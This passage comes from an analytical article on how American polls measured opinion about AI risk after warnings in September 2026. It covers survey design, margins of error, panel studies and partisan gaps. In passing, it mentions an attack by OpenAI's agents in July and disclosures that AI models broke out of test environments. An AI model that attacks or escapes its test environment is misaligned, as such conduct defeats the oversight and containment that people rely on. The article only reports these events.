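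The study would have to be large. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups when support is near 50%. They need about this many people in each:

*n* = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. If 30% of participants drop out before the follow-up, the researchers need to recruit about 2,240 people per group, or 11,200 in all. That is feasible, since Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for an experiment on AI's economic effects.

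Researchers would also need to ask participants whether they had already heard the warnings. After September 2026, many people in the control group would know what company leaders had said, so the experiment would partly measure the effect of a reminder and would be harder to run than in 2023.

### What do people want after hearing both sides?

A deliberative poll gives people more time and information than a survey experiment does. Organisers survey a sample of the public, then give participants balanced briefing materials and let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts. Afterwards, they repeat the survey. A control group that doesn't deliberate can show whether opinion was changing anyway.

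Stanford University has run similar deliberations on other AI topics. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes one from October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law. That law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, so the discussion was not about advanced AI or extinction. The lab has also convened a forum on AI agents with companies such as DoorDash and Microsoft. Agents are closer to the campaigners' concerns, but the forum is about how people want companies to develop them, not whether to stop developing them.

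The University of Maryland's survey on AI regulation let people read arguments on both sides, but it did not ask about a pause. The Harvard event concerned extinction and included counterarguments. However, the moderator raised them and an advocate answered them, so the audience did not hear from an expert who thinks the danger is negligible.

A deliberative poll on a pause would be valuable because much depends on details that ordinary polls leave out, such as how long the pause would last and whether China would join. The hardest part would be agreeing on the briefing. Giving Yann LeCun and Nate Soares equal time would make expert opinion look evenly split between the extremes, but quoting only the median researcher's 5% estimate would hide how far experts disagree. A small deliberation could also miss all but large changes in opinion, since the simple margin of error is about ±7 points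 with 202 people and about ±14 with 52.

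## Did the warnings of September 2026 move public opinion?

The best available comparison shows no change in American opinion after the warnings of September 2026. In March, 55% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In late September, more than two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, 53% said so. The main shift came in the year before March, when opinion worsened a great deal. But people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer to a question about daily life.

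The warnings reached a very large audience within days, so a big effect should be visible in national polls. Nobody could keep a random half of the country from hearing the news, so the only option is to compare polls from before September 8, when Coxon posted, with polls from afterwards. That comparison is fair only when the same pollster asks the same question both times.

### Harm and good in daily life

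Quinnipiac has published three results for its question:

| Interviews | Adults | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3–7, 2025 | 1,562 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 19–23, 2026 | 1,397 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 24–27, 2026 | 1,202 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

A change between two polls has a wider margin of error than either poll alone, because chance affects both. For March and September, the reported margins are ±3.3 and ±3.5 points, so the margin for the change is:

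√(3.3² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.8

The share expecting more harm fell by 2 points, but given the margin of error, the true change was probably between a 7-point fall and a 3-point rise. The earlier 11-point rise is too large for chance to explain. Quinnipiac's margin of error for April 2025 does not account for weighting, but even with the same allowance for weighting as in March, the margin of error on the 11-point rise would be only about ±4.5 points.

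Worry about jobs probably contributed more to the rise than worry about extinction did. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that over the same 11 months, the share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. The share of workers concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete had hardly changed between 2023 and Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, when it was 21%, but it reached 30% by March 2026. Opinion became more negative even though more people were using AI. In March, 51% had used it to research a topic, up from 37%.

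The warnings may have had an effect too small for these polls to detect. If they reached half of all adults and persuaded 4% of those people to switch from expecting more good to expecting more harm, the national share expecting more harm would rise by 2 points, well within the margin of error. Other events also took place between March and September, including the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, and some of them could have hidden an effect or been mistaken for one.

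### Fear of extinction

Since 2023, YouGov has asked the more relevant question of how concerned people are that AI will wipe out humanity. In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% that November (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023) and had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. YouGov (2025) then found an increase between March and June 2025.

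The first of those polls came a few weeks after the open letter calling for a pause. Concern then fell by 10 points in 20 months, which suggests that alarm after a burst of warnings can fade. However, without a poll from before the letter, nobody can tell whether the letter had raised concern. In April 2023 the question also followed two others, including one about the pause, and they may have influenced the answers.

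Gallup found a similar pattern. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The 2026 result predates the warnings, since Semafor covered it in July. Campaigners can report a sharp rise by starting the comparison in 2025, and AI companies can report no change by starting in 2023. Only adults under 30 are clearly more negative than in 2023, with the share who see more harm than good rising from 30% to 47%.

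The share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives, it barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A three-year comparison can't show whether the September warnings moved opinion, especially as concern among all adults was already rising in 2025.

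The best hint that the warnings had an effect comes from a poll YouGov conducted for The Economist on September 18–21, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The rise in the title could be an effect of the warnings, or it could have begun months earlier, like the one Quinnipiac had measured by March.

### Polls that only look like a trend

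Many apparent changes in opinion come from comparing different questions. Landymore wrote that most Americans are "now" terrified of AI, citing the Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. One poll cannot show a change, and a similar question had already found a majority a year earlier. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in October 2025, 53% of adults told Yahoo News and YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. But in Jain's survey from May and June 2026, only 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. Differences in wording and samples explain these three figures far more plausibly than a trend in which fear of extinction halved by early summer and more than doubled by September.

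Questions about the pace of AI can mislead in the same way. The table includes results from Fox News (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), and Economist/YouGov (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Answer, as reported | Share |
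|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| Pew Research Center | February | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |
| Economist/YouGov | May | AI development is moving too fast | 71% |
| AP-NORC | Late September | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

These figures come from four pollsters with different samples and wording, so the seven-point fall across them is not good evidence that the warnings made people less worried about speed. Pew's results also include 16% who were not sure, while AP-NORC's three substantive answers add up to 99%. Counting only people who gave an opinion turns a one-point rise between these two polls into a 10-point fall, from 75% who chose "too quickly" in Pew's poll to 65% who chose "too fast" in AP-NORC's.

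Results from the same pollster may not be comparable if the wording of its questions changed. Quinnipiac found 80% of adults concerned about AI in March and 73% in September, but the September question was about AI as a threat to human survival. In April 2025, 59% expected AI to do more good than harm for "medical advances". In March 2026, the figure was 43%, but that question was about "health care", which also covers insurance claims and time with a doctor.

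The CBS News results from May and September are also hard to compare. In May, CBS News asked about jobs and the companies' motives, but its main findings in September were about the pace of development and whether AI models would harm people on their own. CBS News reported that most Americans worried that they would, but that result alone can't show whether more people worried than before. The AI Policy Institute's June survey would be a good baseline if the institute repeated its questions about a pause.

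Data for Progress released its poll on the Sanders–Casar bill on September 9, a day after Coxon's posts. It probably did most or all of the interviews before he posted, because a polling firm needs time to interview more than 1,300 people, weight their answers and write up the results. The 68% support for the bill is therefore better evidence of opinion before the posts than of their effect. The poll still came after other warnings that summer, including the disclosures about AI models breaking out of test environments.

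### Asking the same people again

A better design would re-interview the same people, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center did earlier in 2026. Two separate samples can differ by chance in whom they include, and that difference can look like a change in opinion. A panel removes most of this problem by comparing each person with their own earlier answer. For two waves of equal size, the margin of error for a change is roughly:

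panel margin ≈ margin for separate samples × √(1 − *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between people's first and second answers. If *r* is 0.5, the margin shrinks by about 30%.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. It calculated each change with and without the advantage of the panel (the ranges are 95% intervals):

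| Opinion | Feb.–Mar. | Jun.–Jul. | Change between full samples | Average change in the same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against building data centers nearby | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (6.9 to 16.6) | +12.5 (9.0 to 16.1) |
| Government regulation of AI is too weak so far | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to 7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to 7.1) |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to 2.4) | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.3) |

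Using a panel narrowed the margin of error for data centers from about ±4.9 to ±3.6 points. Separate samples would need to be almost twice as large to be that precise. Americans' views on local data centers shifted a lot within four months, but the changes in their views on regulation and on AI's overall impact were small enough to be due to chance.

Interviewing ended on July 19, so these results show only how opinion was changing before the warnings. Interviewing the same people again in the autumn would have been an excellent test, with a margin of error small enough to detect a shift of about four points. The survey already includes a question on how much people have heard about AI. Adding one about the warnings would let researchers compare changes in opinion among people who had heard them with changes among those who hadn't.

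That would still be weaker than an experiment, because people who follow the news closely differ from those who don't. Repeated interviews can also make participants pay more attention to AI.

### President Trump and the party gap

Within a week, Republicans heard an opposing message from President Trump, who on September 14 called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Voters often take cues from their party's leaders, particularly on subjects they know little about. They were likely to do so on AI because the parties' voters had not yet divided over it as sharply as over other issues. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), respondents judged whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better than Trump, and the partisan gap was smallest on AI regulation.

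Opposite reactions among Democrats and Republicans could have left the national figures unchanged. If each party makes up a third of adults, a 6-point rise in concern among Democrats and a 6-point fall among Republicans would cancel out. Quinnipiac's total of 53% is therefore consistent with the warnings alarming one party while Trump reassured the other.

Still, Trump does not seem to have persuaded most of his own voters. In Politico's poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, though some of them had answered before he made the remark. In AP-NORC's poll, which came later, about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, although Trump had opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage, as the Associated Press reported.

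The parties had also begun to diverge before September. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. By March 2026, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac they were *very* concerned about AI. That 21-point gap is close to the 24-point gap in YouGov's poll after the warnings, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The polls asked different questions, but their results show no sign of a sudden split in September.

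The apparent size of the gap between the parties depends partly on which answers a journalist reports. If people who were "somewhat" concerned are included, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans in Quinnipiac's March poll were concerned, a gap of only 11 points.

The Rutgers survey *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* suggests that politics was already influencing opinions of AI. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%. The reversal happened as the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican who promotes AI, so some answers may have reflected views of who was in charge of AI. The survey used an opt-in sample, but that alone is unlikely to explain a reversal this large.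 The parties remained close on policy, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in favour of strict regulation.

Trump's message later became less clear. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Republicans who follow the president's lead could find support for either view. Pollsters could measure his influence by showing each statement to a different random group of Republicans and comparing their answers.

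### News coverage and politicians

The warnings had a much clearer effect on the news than on public opinion. SmarterArticles noted that CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios covered Evan Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk. Politico, CBS News, YouGov, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC surveyed Americans about AI during the rest of September, and Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to the recent warnings. Each new poll gave journalists another story about public alarm, so a reader could easily have concluded that opinion had changed suddenly, even if most of the people who were alarmed had been worried since the spring.

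Some politicians reacted just as quickly. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, said, "We need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place". He wanted mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime. Common Dreams published his comments in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) on September 16, eight days after Coxon's posts.

Senators can respond to news coverage, or to a guess about what voters will soon think, even if public opinion hasn't changed. The warnings also don't explain all of that month's political activity, since Sanders and Casar had announced their bill five days before Coxon resigned. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% of Americans already thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. For campaigners, getting politicians to act on that demand for regulation could matter more than raising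 it by a few points.
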